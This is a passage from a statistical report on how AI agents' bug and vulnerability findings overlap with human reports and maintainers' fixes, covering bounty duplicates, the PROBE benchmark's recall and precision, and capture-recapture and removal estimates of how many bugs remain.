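The first five rows add up to the 886 assessed reports, of which recipients judged 641 (72%) genuine. The genuine reports include 208 duplicates, because a duplicate of a real flaw still describes a real flaw. Duplicates made up 32% of the genuine reports. They made up 20% of all submissions, but that total also includes rejected and unjudged reports.

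Most of the competing finders in 2025 were people, so the 32% is one of the better estimates of how much an agent's findings overlap with human ones. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) reports that HackerOne describes its platform before February 2026 as a "human-only submission environment". XBOW was an exception, but there were probably few others on its scale. The estimate applies to live websites that the agent tested from outside, in programmes that XBOW chose.

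Some of the 208 may have repeated XBOW's own earlier reports or described flaws the recipients had already found themselves. XBOW reduced repeats of its own reports by grouping near-identical sites, such as test copies of the same website, before searching them.

Also, only flaws that someone had already found count as duplicates. Someone might have found some of the other 433 genuine flaws later, so the share that others would eventually have found is probably higher than 32%.

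By 2026 many duplicate reports came from people using similar AI tools, as the Linux kernel's developers have found. Lang (2026), of Red Hat's cryptography team, described several groups independently using language models to find the same issue while it was still under embargo. Such duplicates are evidence of overlap between agents, and an analyst shouldn't count them as overlap with human work.

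Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. This is a share of bugs, so it isn't directly comparable to XBOW's 32%, which is a share of reports. For example, if Samba had 90 valid bugs, with 30 reported twice and the rest once, 30 of the 120 valid reports, or 25%, would be duplicates. Bagnall had not seen invalid reports repeat one another, so a second report of the same bug may be mild evidence that the bug is real.

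Platforms have also started to discourage duplicate reports, so researchers may submit fewer of them even if their findings overlap as much as before. Ng reports that Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, introduced a tool that can warn researchers about duplicates before they submit. If a researcher heeds the warning, the duplicate isn't recorded. Another project requires researchers to destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency with each report they want considered for a bounty, and they lose it even if the report is a duplicate.

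### Matching findings to later fixes

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by giving an agent an old version of a program and comparing its findings with the bugs that maintainers fixed afterwards. Paina and colleagues did this in PROBE, using the 1 January 2025 versions of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They collected 2,457 bugs that were present on that date and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. These are bugs of all kinds, so the results don't show how many vulnerabilities the agents would find.

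To build this reference set, the researchers started with the 4,763 possible bugs that a model had extracted from bug-fixing commits. Their software dropped 1,418 because it couldn't find the relevant lines in the January 2025 code. A coding agent rejected another 844 because the bug didn't exist yet on that date, and removing duplicates left 2,457.

The list still contains errors. One of the researchers checked 100 entries by hand and rejected 12. An agent that checked the same entries rejected 17, but only six of these were among the researcher's 12, so the team kept the whole list. If 12% of the entries are wrong and no agent could match them, a measured recall of 20.8% corresponds to a true recall of about 24%.

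When the researchers asked an agent to examine a whole project in one session, it found less than 1% of the reference bugs. They therefore divided the projects into 740 smaller jobs, each covering one complex file or a group of simpler ones. This raised recall roughly tenfold, so low overlap can result from how an operator runs a model as well as from the model's ability.

The table shows some of the results for all 20 projects. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does.

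| Model and effort | Findings | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | $164 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |

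Across the ten models tested, the best recall in a single run was 20.8% and the best precision was 8.1%. To save money, the researchers ran one of the ten, Claude Opus 5, on only five projects. Its recall there was 21.2%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's at medium effort.

Recall rose mainly because models reported more findings. GPT-5.6 Luna reported 3.3 times as many findings at its highest setting as at its lowest. Its recall rose by the same factor, while its precision hardly changed. A recall figure therefore means little without the number of findings or the effort used.

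The choice of projects affects recall just as much. Average recall was 3% for sqlglot, which parses database queries, but 41% for liquidjs, which fills in web page templates. Two large projects, sqlglot and the workflow tool Prefect, contain 38% of the reference bugs, so they strongly affect the overall figure. Average recall is 12.6% if every bug has equal weight and 17.9% if every project does.

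### Why precision is low when most findings are real

To check whether precision below 10% meant that most of the findings were false, Paina and colleagues had a panel of models try to reproduce 100 findings from each of nine models. The panel judged about 85% of them valid, including 84% of those that matched no later fix. The rate ranged from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

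The panel probably accepted slightly too many findings. One of the researchers graded 180 of the same findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, reached a decision on 137 and judged 103 of those real, or 75%. The researcher and the panel reached opposite verdicts on nine findings, all of which the panel had accepted. Even at 75%, most of the findings would be real bugs that maintainers had not fixed.

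An incomplete reference set limits the precision that any agent can achieve. Suppose maintainers will eventually fix 1,000 bugs in a program but fix only 300 during the study. An agent that reports exactly those 1,000 bugs has made no mistakes, but its measured precision is 30%. The maximum is

highest possible precision = bugs fixed during the study ÷ all the bugs that maintainers would fix

Nobody knows the second number, so the researchers estimated it from the pace of fixes. They measured time in bug-fixing commits instead of days, because a quiet month might otherwise look like a shortage of bugs. In their simplest model, each remaining bug has a 0.112% chance of being fixed at each of these commits. The share of bugs fixed after *x* commits is then

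F(*x*) = 1 − e^(−0.00112*x*)

For example, sqlglot's maintainers made 979 bug-fixing commits during the study and fixed 512 of the reference bugs. Under the model, those 512 are F(979), or 66.6%, of the reference bugs they would ever fix. At the same pace, they would make about 3,263 such commits in five years and fix F(3,263), or 97.4%. The five-year total is therefore 512 × 0.974 ÷ 0.666, or about 750 bugs.

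Adding up the projects gives 5,195 bugs fixed within five years. The researchers also tried two models in which the chance of a fix can change over time, and their highest estimate for ten years was 9,389. The reference set has 2,457 bugs, so an agent that found exactly the bugs people would fix would have a measured precision of 47% using the five-year total and 26% using the highest ten-year estimate.

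The researchers tested their models by fitting them to the first half of each project's fixes and predicting how many of the known bugs had been fixed in the second half. The three predictions ranged from 928 to 1,008, all below the true number of 1,049. This suggests that fixes tail off more slowly than the models predict and that the true maximum could be lower than estimated. The models also can't establish how many bugs maintainers would ever fix, because their estimates of that total range from 13,030 to 747,859.

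The best measured precision, 8.1%, is less than a third of the 26% maximum, so the short study period explains only part of the low precision. The agents also found many bugs that maintainers may not fix for years, if ever.

### Different kinds of bugs

The agents tended to find different kinds of bugs from the ones maintainers fixed. Paina and colleagues had models sort both groups into 33 types, and these six show some of the largest differences:

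| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Mishandled boundary value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Incorrect text-matching pattern | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| No code for one supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Incorrect public type declaration | 4.5% | 1.1% |

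An agent reading the code can often see the first three kinds of bug in a few lines. For example, a loop may stop one item too early. The other three are harder to notice from the code because something is missing or doesn't match what users expect. But a user who gets an error when loading a supported type of file will notice the problem immediately.

The conditions that trigger the bugs differ in a similar way. About 84% of the bugs the agents found needed only a particular input to trigger them, compared with 74% of the bugs the maintainers fixed. Bugs that appear only in a certain environment, such as one version of a browser, made up 4.7% of the agents' findings and 10.8% of the maintainers' fixes. Bugs that someone has to see on the screen or in a document made up 0.7% of the findings and 3.8% of the fixes.

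Even within a single bug type, repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other far more than with the maintainers' findings. Differences in bug type therefore don't fully explain the low overlap.

The researchers argue that the reference set reflects maintainers' priorities. If maintainers left bugs unfixed only because they lacked time, the unfixed bugs should resemble the fixed ones, but the agents' findings don't. This difference shows that the fixes aren't a random sample of all the bugs, but not that maintainers considered the other bugs and decided they were unimportant. Maintainers often learn about bugs from users, so they may never have heard of the ones that agents find by reading code.

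The overlap could be higher or lower for vulnerabilities. The three bug types closest to security (missing login or permission checks, unsafe output and missing limits on resource use) together made up only about 3.4% of the maintainers' fixes and less than 2% of the agents' findings. People who look for vulnerabilities tend to read code closely, as agents do, so the two groups may find more of the same flaws. But PROBE's three languages prevent most of the memory errors that have long been a main target of security research.

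### How the length of the window affects overlap

The measured overlap also depends on how long the analyst waits for people to find the same bugs. Suppose an agent reports 400 bugs and finds 10% of whatever people later fix:

| Time allowed for fixes | Bugs people fix | Also found by the agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100 | 10 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 18 months | 250 | 25 | 10% | 6.3% |
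| 5 years | 500 | 50 | 10% | 12.5% |

The agent's 400 findings are the same in every row, but its precision rises fivefold as people fix more bugs. Its recall stays the same as long as it finds bugs that people fix early and bugs that they fix late equally well. PROBE's agents were not clearly better at finding either kind. If the reference set included every bug that maintainers would fix within ten years, the agents' average precision would rise from about 7% to an estimated 21–27%.

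A short window could also account for much of NOVA's low overlap. If PROBE's researchers had allowed only two months instead of 18, and maintainers had fixed bugs at an even pace, precision would have been about 0.8%, close to NOVA's 0.6%. The two studies cover different software and different kinds of flaws, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Even so, an overlap below 1% after a few weeks is compatible with a much larger overlap later.

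A longer window makes it harder to trace a later fix back to the original version, because developers rewrite code in the meantime. A bug whose fix can't be traced drops out of the reference set, even if the agent found it.

The people who fixed the bugs may also have used AI to find them. PROBE's window runs to July 2026, so some of the overlap it measures may be between the tested agents and other agents, although the researchers describe the reference bugs as human-fixed. Ending the window before 2025 would largely avoid this problem but make another one worse.

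### Training data that contains the fixes

A model tested on old code may remember the later fixes from its training data, which would make the measured overlap too high. Paina and colleagues removed the projects' later history, used only older versions of the supporting software, and turned off internet access. These steps stopped the agents from looking up the answers but couldn't remove anything the models had already learned.

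The training cut-off dates that vendors have published for these models all fall within PROBE's 18-month window. They range from January 2025 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to May 2026 for Claude Opus 5. If a model was relying on memory, it should do better on bugs fixed before its cut-off than on those fixed afterwards.

The researchers therefore ranked each project's bugs by fix date and checked whether the ones an agent found were fixed unusually early or late, compared with 100,000 random shuffles. Of 27 runs, only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's showed a noticeable preference for bugs fixed early, and a difference that large would arise by chance 0.8% of the time. Even if no model remembered anything, 27 independent runs would have about a 20% chance of producing at least one such result, so the test gives no good evidence of leakage.

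The test could easily have missed some memorization, though. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 came out after the window closed, and their makers haven't published training cut-off dates. If their training data covers all 18 months, they could have memorized early and late fixes equally well, and the test would show no difference. One of these models had the highest precision in the study, 8.1%, so that figure needs more caution than the others.

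Gemini 3.5 Flash's training cut-off is in the first month of the window, so its training data can include very few of the fixes. Its recall was 9.8% and its precision 6.4%, both within the range of the other models, so at least this much overlap is possible with little memorization. This is slightly uncertain because every model received a description of each project written by Claude Opus 5, which has a much later cut-off and might have included something it had memorized.

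The safest approach is to freeze the code after the model's cut-off date. For example, an analyst could run a model with a February 2026 cut-off on code from 1 March and collect fixes until 1 December. But nine months is only half of PROBE's window, so the measured precision would be roughly half as high. People using AI would also have found more of the bugs, so the analyst would need evidence of how each one was found.

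A study limited to vulnerabilities would include far fewer bugs. If people fixed 40 vulnerabilities in those nine months and the agent had found eight of them, its recall would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9–36%. Adding projects would narrow that interval without requiring an older version of the code.

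## Estimating the total number of bugs from the overlap of two searches

If an agent finds 20% of the bugs people reported, it may also have found about 20% of the bugs nobody reported. If so, the overlap between the two searches gives an estimate of all the bugs in the program, including those both searches missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are marked. The method relies on strong assumptions, and searches by agents and people violate most of them.

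### From overlap to total

Suppose an agent finds 120 bugs in a program, people searching separately find 60, and 12 bugs are on both lists. The agent found 12 of the people's 60 bugs, or 20%. If those 60 are typical of all the bugs in the program, the agent's 120 are about 20% of the total, and the total is about 600.

In general, one search finds *n*₁ bugs, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* bugs are on both lists. The share *m* ÷ *n*₂ estimates *n*₁ ÷ *N*, where *N* is the unknown total. Rearranging gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

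*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 120 × 60 ÷ 12 = 600

The same result follows from the counts in a table:

| | People found | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent found | 12 | 108 |
| Agent missed | 48 | Unknown |

Of the bugs the agent found, people missed 108 and found 12, or nine missed for each one found. If the same ratio holds for the bugs the agent missed, of which people found 48, then people missed 48 × 9 = 432 of those. This equals 108 × 48 ÷ 12, the form that *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses to estimate unrecorded deaths. Adding the 432 to the 168 distinct bugs on the two lists gives 600 again.

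The estimate tends to be too high when there are few matches. One match fewer would raise it by 55, to 655, but one match more would lower it by only 46, to 554. Chapman's correction largely removes this bias:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1 = 121 × 61 ÷ 13 − 1 ≈ 567

Even if every assumption holds, the estimate has a wide margin of error due to chance. A 95% confidence interval for this example runs from about 390 to 980. If all three counts were ten times larger, the estimate would be 6,000 and the interval about 5,200 to 7,000, which is much narrower relative to the estimate.

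The Lincoln-Petersen formula divides by zero when the two searches share no bugs. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, ran into this when it applied the formula to its own review data. Chapman's version would give 7,380 for lists of 120 and 60 with no overlap, but that estimate is unreliable. Reporting a minimum is safer. If the program had 2,400 bugs, the two searches would share three on average and none only about 5% of the time, so the total is probably above 2,400.

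### Earlier uses in software

Estimating a population from repeated encounters dates to at least 1787, according to *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*. Software engineers later used the method in inspections, where several reviewers read the same design or code and the overlap in their findings suggests how many faults remain. In 1993 Vander Wiel and Votta tested it on simulated design reviews, because in real reviews they could not control how easy each fault was to find.

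Microsoft Research's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* (2014) applied the formula to bugs found by a company's engineers and by outside researchers. In its invented example, the engineers find 40 bugs, the outsiders find 20, and four are shared. The post gives a total of 100, but its own formula gives 40 × 20 ÷ 4 = 200. The post takes four out of 20 as the outsiders' success rate, but this is the share of the outsiders' bugs that the engineers found. The outsiders found four of the engineers' 40 bugs, or 10%, which implies that their 20 bugs are 10% of a total of 200.

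In *The Undiscovered* (2015), the security researcher Dan Geer proposed using the method to estimate the number of unknown vulnerabilities, and knew of nobody who had done so. He wanted to help answer the security writer Bruce Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one vulnerability is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes no noticeable difference if it has 6,000. Geer suggested hiring three or more teams to attack the same target independently, or having three or more firms analyse the same code.

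Agents reduce the human work in such an experiment, since they can automate one or more of the searches. But the estimate is reliable only if its assumptions hold. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists the usual four: a fixed population, correct matching, independent lists, and an equal chance of appearing on a list.

### A fixed population

For the estimate to be valid, the people and the agent must search for the same set of bugs. This is rarely true of operational data. People's reports accumulate over years, and maintainers fix some of the reported bugs in that time, whereas an agent may scan the code in a few days.

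For example, say the program had 600 bugs and people found 60, but maintainers fixed 30 of those before the agent's scan. An agent that finds 20% of the remaining 570 bugs will find 114, including six of the 30 reported bugs that are still there. An analyst who uses all 60 reports will get 114 × 60 ÷ 6 = 1,140, almost twice the original 600. Using only the 30 unfixed reports gives 570, the correct total at the time of the scan.

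New code causes a similar error. If 20 of the agent's 120 bugs are in code that developers added after the human search, that search could not have found them. Leaving them out lowers the estimate from 600 to 500, which covers only the older code.

Microsoft Research suggests limiting the comparison to code that two versions of a product share. It also suggests using bugs that both sides found so recently, given the usual time to a fix, that few will have been fixed. With an agent, a simpler solution is to run it on the version that people searched, without access to later fixes.

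### Correct matching

The number of matches is usually the smallest of the three counts, so errors in it affect the estimate most. A missed match raises the estimate, and a false match lowers it. If the analyst finds 16 matches instead of 12, the estimate falls from 600 to 450. With 10 matches, it rises to 720.

False findings also raise the estimate, because they add to the agent's count but seldom match anything people found. If only 96 of the agent's 120 findings were real, including all 12 matches, the estimate would fall from 600 to 480. An analyst should use confirmed findings, remove duplicates, and apply the same standard to both lists. If the people's list contains only vulnerabilities, the agent's list shouldn't include ordinary bugs.

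### Independent searches

The searches are independent if finding a bug in one doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. Agents can make the overlap larger or smaller than it would be if the searches were independent. For example, an operator may tell an agent which bugs are already public so that it can avoid them. This has the same effect as fixing those bugs before the scan, so there are fewer matches and the estimate is too high.

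An agent that remembers public reports from its training data causes the opposite problem. If memory adds 12 of the people's bugs to the agent's list, the agent has 132 findings and 24 matches, and the estimate falls from 600 to 330. The estimate would also fall if people used a similar model to find some of their 60 bugs.

Lists can also depend on each other for administrative reasons. The Bohol researchers found that two official lists of deaths were closely linked, so they merged them before comparing them with church records. An analyst could likewise merge a project's bug tracker with its bounty reports, because maintainers often copy entries from one to the other.

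### Equal chances of discovery

Even if two searches never influence each other, their overlap can give a misleading estimate when some bugs are easier to find than others in each search. This problem doesn't arise if one of the searches is equally likely to find any bug. For example, if the agent had a 20% chance of finding each bug, it would find about 20% of the bugs that people found, however they chose where to look.

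Either program in the table would produce the counts in the running example. Within each group of bugs, the two searches are independent and every bug is equally easy to find.

| Program | Group | Bugs | Agent finds | People find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2,040 bugs | Easy | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| | Hard | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 2 |
| B: 375 bugs | File-reading code | 125 | 100 | 10 | 8 |
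| | Web interface | 250 | 20 | 50 | 4 |

In both programs, the agent finds 120 bugs, people find 60, and 12 are shared, so the estimated total is 600. This is far too low for program A because both searches tend to find the same easy bugs, and too high for program B because the agent and the people concentrate on different parts of the code.

Real agents are more likely to find some bugs than others. Paina and colleagues found that, within the same type of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with maintainers' fixes. An agent with an equal chance of finding every bug would overlap with both to about the same extent. Maintainers are unlikely to have equal chances either, because many of the bugs they fix come from user reports.

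If an analyst knows which group each bug belongs to, estimating each group separately can correct the error. For program A, the estimates would be 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40 easy bugs and 100 × 40 ÷ 2 = 2,000 hard ones. Geer reports that Vander Wiel and Votta recommended such grouping, as long as more than one reviewer finds some of the faults in each group. The two matches among the hard bugs barely meet that condition. With only one match, the estimate of hard bugs would double to 4,000, and with three it would fall to about 1,300.

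Difficulty is also hard to judge for bugs that nobody has found. Grouping them by file, programming language or type of flaw is more practical, but bugs within a group may still vary in difficulty.

Some bugs may have no chance of appearing on one of the lists. If the agent reads only the server's source code and people test only the mobile app, an estimate for the whole product makes no sense. Microsoft Research therefore defines the total as the bugs of a known kind that current methods would eventually find. A capture-recapture estimate shouldn't include kinds of flaws that nobody yet knows how to look for.

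### How dependence changes the estimate

The combined effect of influence and unequal chances can be expressed as an odds ratio. It compares people's odds of finding a bug that the agent found with their odds of finding one that the agent missed. The first odds are 12 to 108. The second are 48 to the unknown number of bugs that neither search found, so

odds ratio = (12 × unseen bugs) ÷ (108 × 48)

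unseen bugs = 432 × odds ratio

A ratio of 1 means the two lists are independent overall. A ratio above 1 means the searches tend to find the same bugs, and a ratio below 1 means they tend to find different ones.

| Odds ratio | Agent's bugs that people found | Agent's misses that people found | Unseen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 25% | 144 | 312 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 432 | 600 |
| 3 | 10% | 3.6% | 1,296 | 1,464 |

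Program A has a ratio of about 4.3 and program B a ratio of about 0.5. An analyst can't determine from the two lists which is closer to the truth. The lists provide three counts, but explaining them takes four unknowns: the total, the success rate of each search and the odds ratio. Any ratio fits the counts perfectly if the total changes to match. Longer lists would reduce the effect of chance but would not solve this problem.

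*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) calls the observed lists "completely uninformative" about the share of the population they cover unless the analyst adds an assumption. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) concludes that an analyst who can't justify such an assumption should not publish an estimate.

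Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, offer a less drastic option. The analyst chooses a plausible range for the odds ratio and reports all the totals consistent with it. In the running example, an odds ratio between one third and 3 gives a total between 312 and 1,464. Allowing for chance as well widens this to roughly 240 to 2,600. Reporting this very wide range is more honest than giving only the estimate of 600.

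If an analyst could show that the ratio is at least 1, then 600 would be a minimum, apart from chance variation. This is hard to show for agents and people, because both probably find conspicuous bugs more often than subtle ones, which raises the ratio. But they also tend to find different types of bugs, which lowers it.

Two similar agents provide a clearer example. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* had models review code changes that had introduced 265 known vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Sol found 202, GPT-5.6 Sol found 148, and 144 of these were found by both. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 208, well below the true 265. The estimate assumes that the two models' findings are independent, which implies that fewer than two vulnerabilities were missed by both, but the actual number was 59. The odds that GPT-5.6 Sol found a vulnerability were about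 37 times as high if GPT-6 Sol had also found it.

Adding more models didn't remove the problem. All eight models in the study missed the same 23 vulnerabilities, although independent errors would produce fewer than one such miss on average. According to the study, some targets may have been harder, but errors by the judge or shared training data could also be responsible.

An odds ratio of 37 made the estimate only 22% too low because the two models had found 206 of the 265 vulnerabilities. In the running example, the same ratio would give a total of about 16,000. People probably resemble an agent less than two OpenAI models resemble each other, so 37 is probably too high a ratio for a human search and an agent search. But the comparison shows that dependence distorts the estimate most when both searches have found only a small share of the bugs.

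### What a third search adds

Measuring dependence between two lists requires at least one more list, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using three or more. Suppose a fuzzer also searches the program in the running example and finds 138 bugs:

| | Fuzzer found | Fuzzer missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and people found | 4 | 8 |
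| Only agent found, of the two | 18 | 90 |
| Only people found, of the two | 8 | 40 |
| Neither found | 108 | Unknown |

All four counts are known for the bugs that the fuzzer found (middle column), so the odds ratio between the agent and the people for those bugs is (4 × 108) ÷ (18 × 8) = 3. If the ratio is also 3 for the bugs the fuzzer missed, the number of unseen bugs is 3 × 90 × 40 ÷ 8 = 1,350. Adding the 276 distinct bugs on the three lists gives a total of 1,626.

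Statisticians usually make this calculation with a log-linear model. The model calculates the logarithm of the expected count in each cell of the table by adding a baseline, a term for each search that found the bug, a term for each pair of searches that both found it, and a term if all three found it. There are eight terms but only seven known counts, so the analyst has to fix one term, normally by setting the three-way term to zero. This is the same as assuming that the odds ratio of 3 applies to both columns.

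Simpler models leave out some pair terms. Three lists allow eight combinations of pair terms, and *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* fitted all eight. Simpler models are less sensitive to chance but can be badly wrong if the omitted links are real. An analyst can test the omitted pair terms against the data but has to assume that there is no three-way term. "We have no way of checking this assumption," the statistician Stephen Fienberg wrote in 1972, in a passage that Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues quote.

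The three-way assumption could easily fail here. Fuzzers find mostly crashes, and the agent's and the people's findings may overlap more for crashes than for missing permission checks. The ratio for the bugs the fuzzer missed would then be below 3. If it were 1, the total would be 726.

Comparing the estimates from each pair of lists is a common check, but the estimates can be close to each other and still too low, because all the searches find the same easy bugs. In this example, the agent and the people give 600, the people and the fuzzer give 690, and the agent and the fuzzer give 753, all less than half of 1,626.

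Three-list estimates also rely on very small counts. If the matcher fails to connect the fuzzer's report of one bug to the other two reports of it, the number of bugs on all three lists falls from four to three, and the estimated total drops to about 1,185. In an invented example from Sun and colleagues, three samples catch 51 of 100 individuals, but only one individual is in all three. The log-linear formula estimates that 74 were never caught, but the true number is 49.

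Using more than two lists of bugs allows weaker assumptions, but some untestable assumption always remains. The extra lists should come from searches that work differently, since another run of the same agent would mostly miss the same bugs. Estimators designed for many runs of one agent have the same limitation.

### The removal method

The removal method needs no matching between the findings of two searches. It uses the fall in the catch after the first search's bugs are gone. In the running example, the agent finds 120 bugs and maintainers fix them all. A second search with the same effort then finds 96. If each search finds the same share *p* of the bugs present, then

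first catch: *n*₁ = *pN*

second catch: *n*₂ = *p*(*N* − *n*₁)

Subtracting gives *n*₁ − *n*₂ = *pn*₁. The share *p* is therefore (120 − 96) ÷ 120 = 20%, and the total is

*N* = *n*₁² ÷ (*n*₁ − *n*₂) = 120² ÷ 24 = 600

One advantage of using agents for this method is that an operator can repeat a search with the same model, instructions and budget, whereas people get tired or learn from the first attempt. Changing the model between the two searches, or making a fix that introduces new bugs, would invalidate the comparison.

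Unequal difficulty is a more serious problem. *Removal modelling in ecology* (Rodriguez de Rivera and McCrea, 2021) reports that wrongly assuming equal chances of capture leads to an underestimate. In Program A, the agent finds 20 easy bugs and 100 hard ones in its first search, then 10 easy and 95 hard ones in its second. The number found falls from 120 to 105, which gives an estimate of 960, less than half of the true 2,040. Most of the fall occurs because there are few easy bugs to find, which is little evidence of how many hard ones remain.

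A third search can test the assumptions. If the success rate is constant, the third search should find *n*₂² ÷ *n*₁ bugs. For program A this would be about 92, but the agent would find about 95. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about ten, so the test would almost certainly miss the problem. Rodriguez de Rivera and McCrea also warn that a count that matches the prediction is ambiguous, because new arrivals (in software, bugs in newly written code) can hide a falling success rate.

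Geer suggested treating a product's patches over time as a removal process. A steady flow of patches would then suggest that flaws are too dense for fixing to reduce them noticeably. But this ignores search effort, which rose sharply when agents became common in 2026. Patches could increase because people and agents are searching harder, even if fewer bugs remain. Ecologists have versions of the method that adjust for changing effort, but these require a record of that effort, which public patch lists don't contain.

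### HackerOne's estimate of 8,000

In April 2026, two HackerOne executives, Aggarwal and Singh, used the removal method in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* to argue that AI has shown vulnerabilities to be dense. They credit Geer and begin with two human teams that attack the same target in turn. The first team finds 80 vulnerabilities and the second finds 60, which gives an estimated total of 80² ÷ (80 − 60) = 320. They then imagine an AI system that finds 800 in its first search and 720 in its second, which gives 800² ÷ (800 − 720) = 8,000, or 25 times as many.

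The arithmetic is right, but all four catches are hypothetical, so the example isn't evidence about any real program. The article also gives no margin of error, and the result depends heavily on a small difference between two large numbers. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about the square root of their sum, here √(800 + 720), or 39.

| Fall in catch | Estimated total |
|---|---|
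| 80 + 39 = 119 | About 5,400 |
| 80 | 8,000 |
| 80 − 39 = 41 | About 15,600 |

The result would land within this range only about two-thirds of the time. Covering about 95% of results means allowing for twice the variation, so the fall could be anywhere from 2 to 158 and the total anywhere from about 4,100 to 320,000. The catches could therefore rule out a small total but couldn't set a useful upper limit.

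The estimate for the human teams is no more certain. The second catch was 20 smaller than the first, but this difference typically varies by about 12, which gives totals from roughly 200 to 780. If it varied by twice as much, the second catch could equal or exceed the first, and the formula would give no sensible answer.

Aggarwal and Singh explain the jump from 320 to 8,000 by saying that the human teams' earlier methods reached only some of the vulnerabilities. This is a good explanation, but 8,000 may likewise be only the number that this AI system can reach.

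The real examples can't replace the invented ones. Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for two weeks and filed 112 reports, but there was no equal second search. On the same set of about 1,000 open-source repositories, Opus 4.6 caused around 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds and Mythos caused 595, but these were different models, and nobody had removed the first model's bugs before the second one ran.

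Repeating the experiment with real catches would give a much better estimate if the agent found a larger share of the bugs. If a program had 8,000 bugs and each search found half of those remaining, the catches would be 4,000 and 2,000. The difference between them would typically vary by about 77, so the estimate would typically fall between about 7,700 and 8,300.

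## What repeated runs and several models reveal

The removal method requires an operator to wait until maintainers have fixed the bugs from the first search. It is quicker to run the same agent several times on unchanged code and count how often each finding recurs. Another run will probably find few new bugs if most findings recur in every run, and more if many appear only once.

### Why the same agent reports different bugs

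A language model generates text partly at random, so two runs with identical instructions can soon diverge. In one run, the agent may open a different file, or read the same line but wrongly treat it as made safe by an earlier check.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, isolated the effect of these differing conclusions. Their IBM Research group built BugStone-E2E, which turns fixes for published vulnerabilities into rules and looks for code in other programs that breaks them. They ran it ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library. Ordinary software picked the places to check, so every run started from the same 8,115 locations, and OpenAI's small gpt-5-mini model then judged each one.

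Each of the ten runs reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the findings often differed from run to run. Together, the runs reported 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs, 132 in two to nine, and 55 in only one. Nobody confirmed these findings, because the experiment stopped before the stage in which the agent tries to trigger each flaw.

Nearly all the variation came from different verdicts on the same code. In 1,061 of the 1,087 cases where one run lacked a finding that another had, the model had judged the location safe. Verdicts also tended to change in groups. The model judged locations in small batches from the same file, and all 509 locations with directly conflicting verdicts were in 153 of the 1,345 batches. One wrong assumption about a file can therefore add or remove several findings at once.

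A single run gives an operator some idea of how stable a finding is. Of the findings supported by more than one judgment within a run, 73% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of those supported by only one.

### What one more run would add

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) shows how to forecast the results of further fuzzing with statistics from ecology. It treats each path through a program as a species and each test input as one captured animal. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed mainly from the rare ones they have caught, because they would almost certainly have caught the common ones anyway.

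The simplest forecast is the Good-Turing estimate, which Böhme traces to Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War:

chance that the next input reaches a new path = paths reached exactly once ÷ inputs so far

In one example, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on an image library in 12 hours, and 447 paths came up exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million, or one in 142,000.

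An agent reports many findings in each run, so the version for runs is slightly different:

share of the next run's findings that will be new = *Q*₁ ÷ *V*

Here *Q*₁ is the number of findings that appeared in exactly one run, and *V* is the total number of reports, counting a finding once for every run that contained it. For Pillow, *Q*₁ is 55 and *V* is 1,343, which gives 4.1%. An average run had 134 findings, so an eleventh run should add five or six new ones.

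This works partly because the order of the ten runs is arbitrary. Any run could have come last, and the last run adds only the findings that no other run has. Each run had between one and ten such findings, averaging 5.5, so an eleventh run should add about 5.5 or slightly fewer.

### What many more runs would add

Anne Chao's estimator goes further and estimates how many findings would eventually appear. Suppose an agent can report *N* findings and has the same chance *p* of reporting each one in any run. After *n* runs, the expected numbers are

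in no run: *N*(1 − *p*)^*n*

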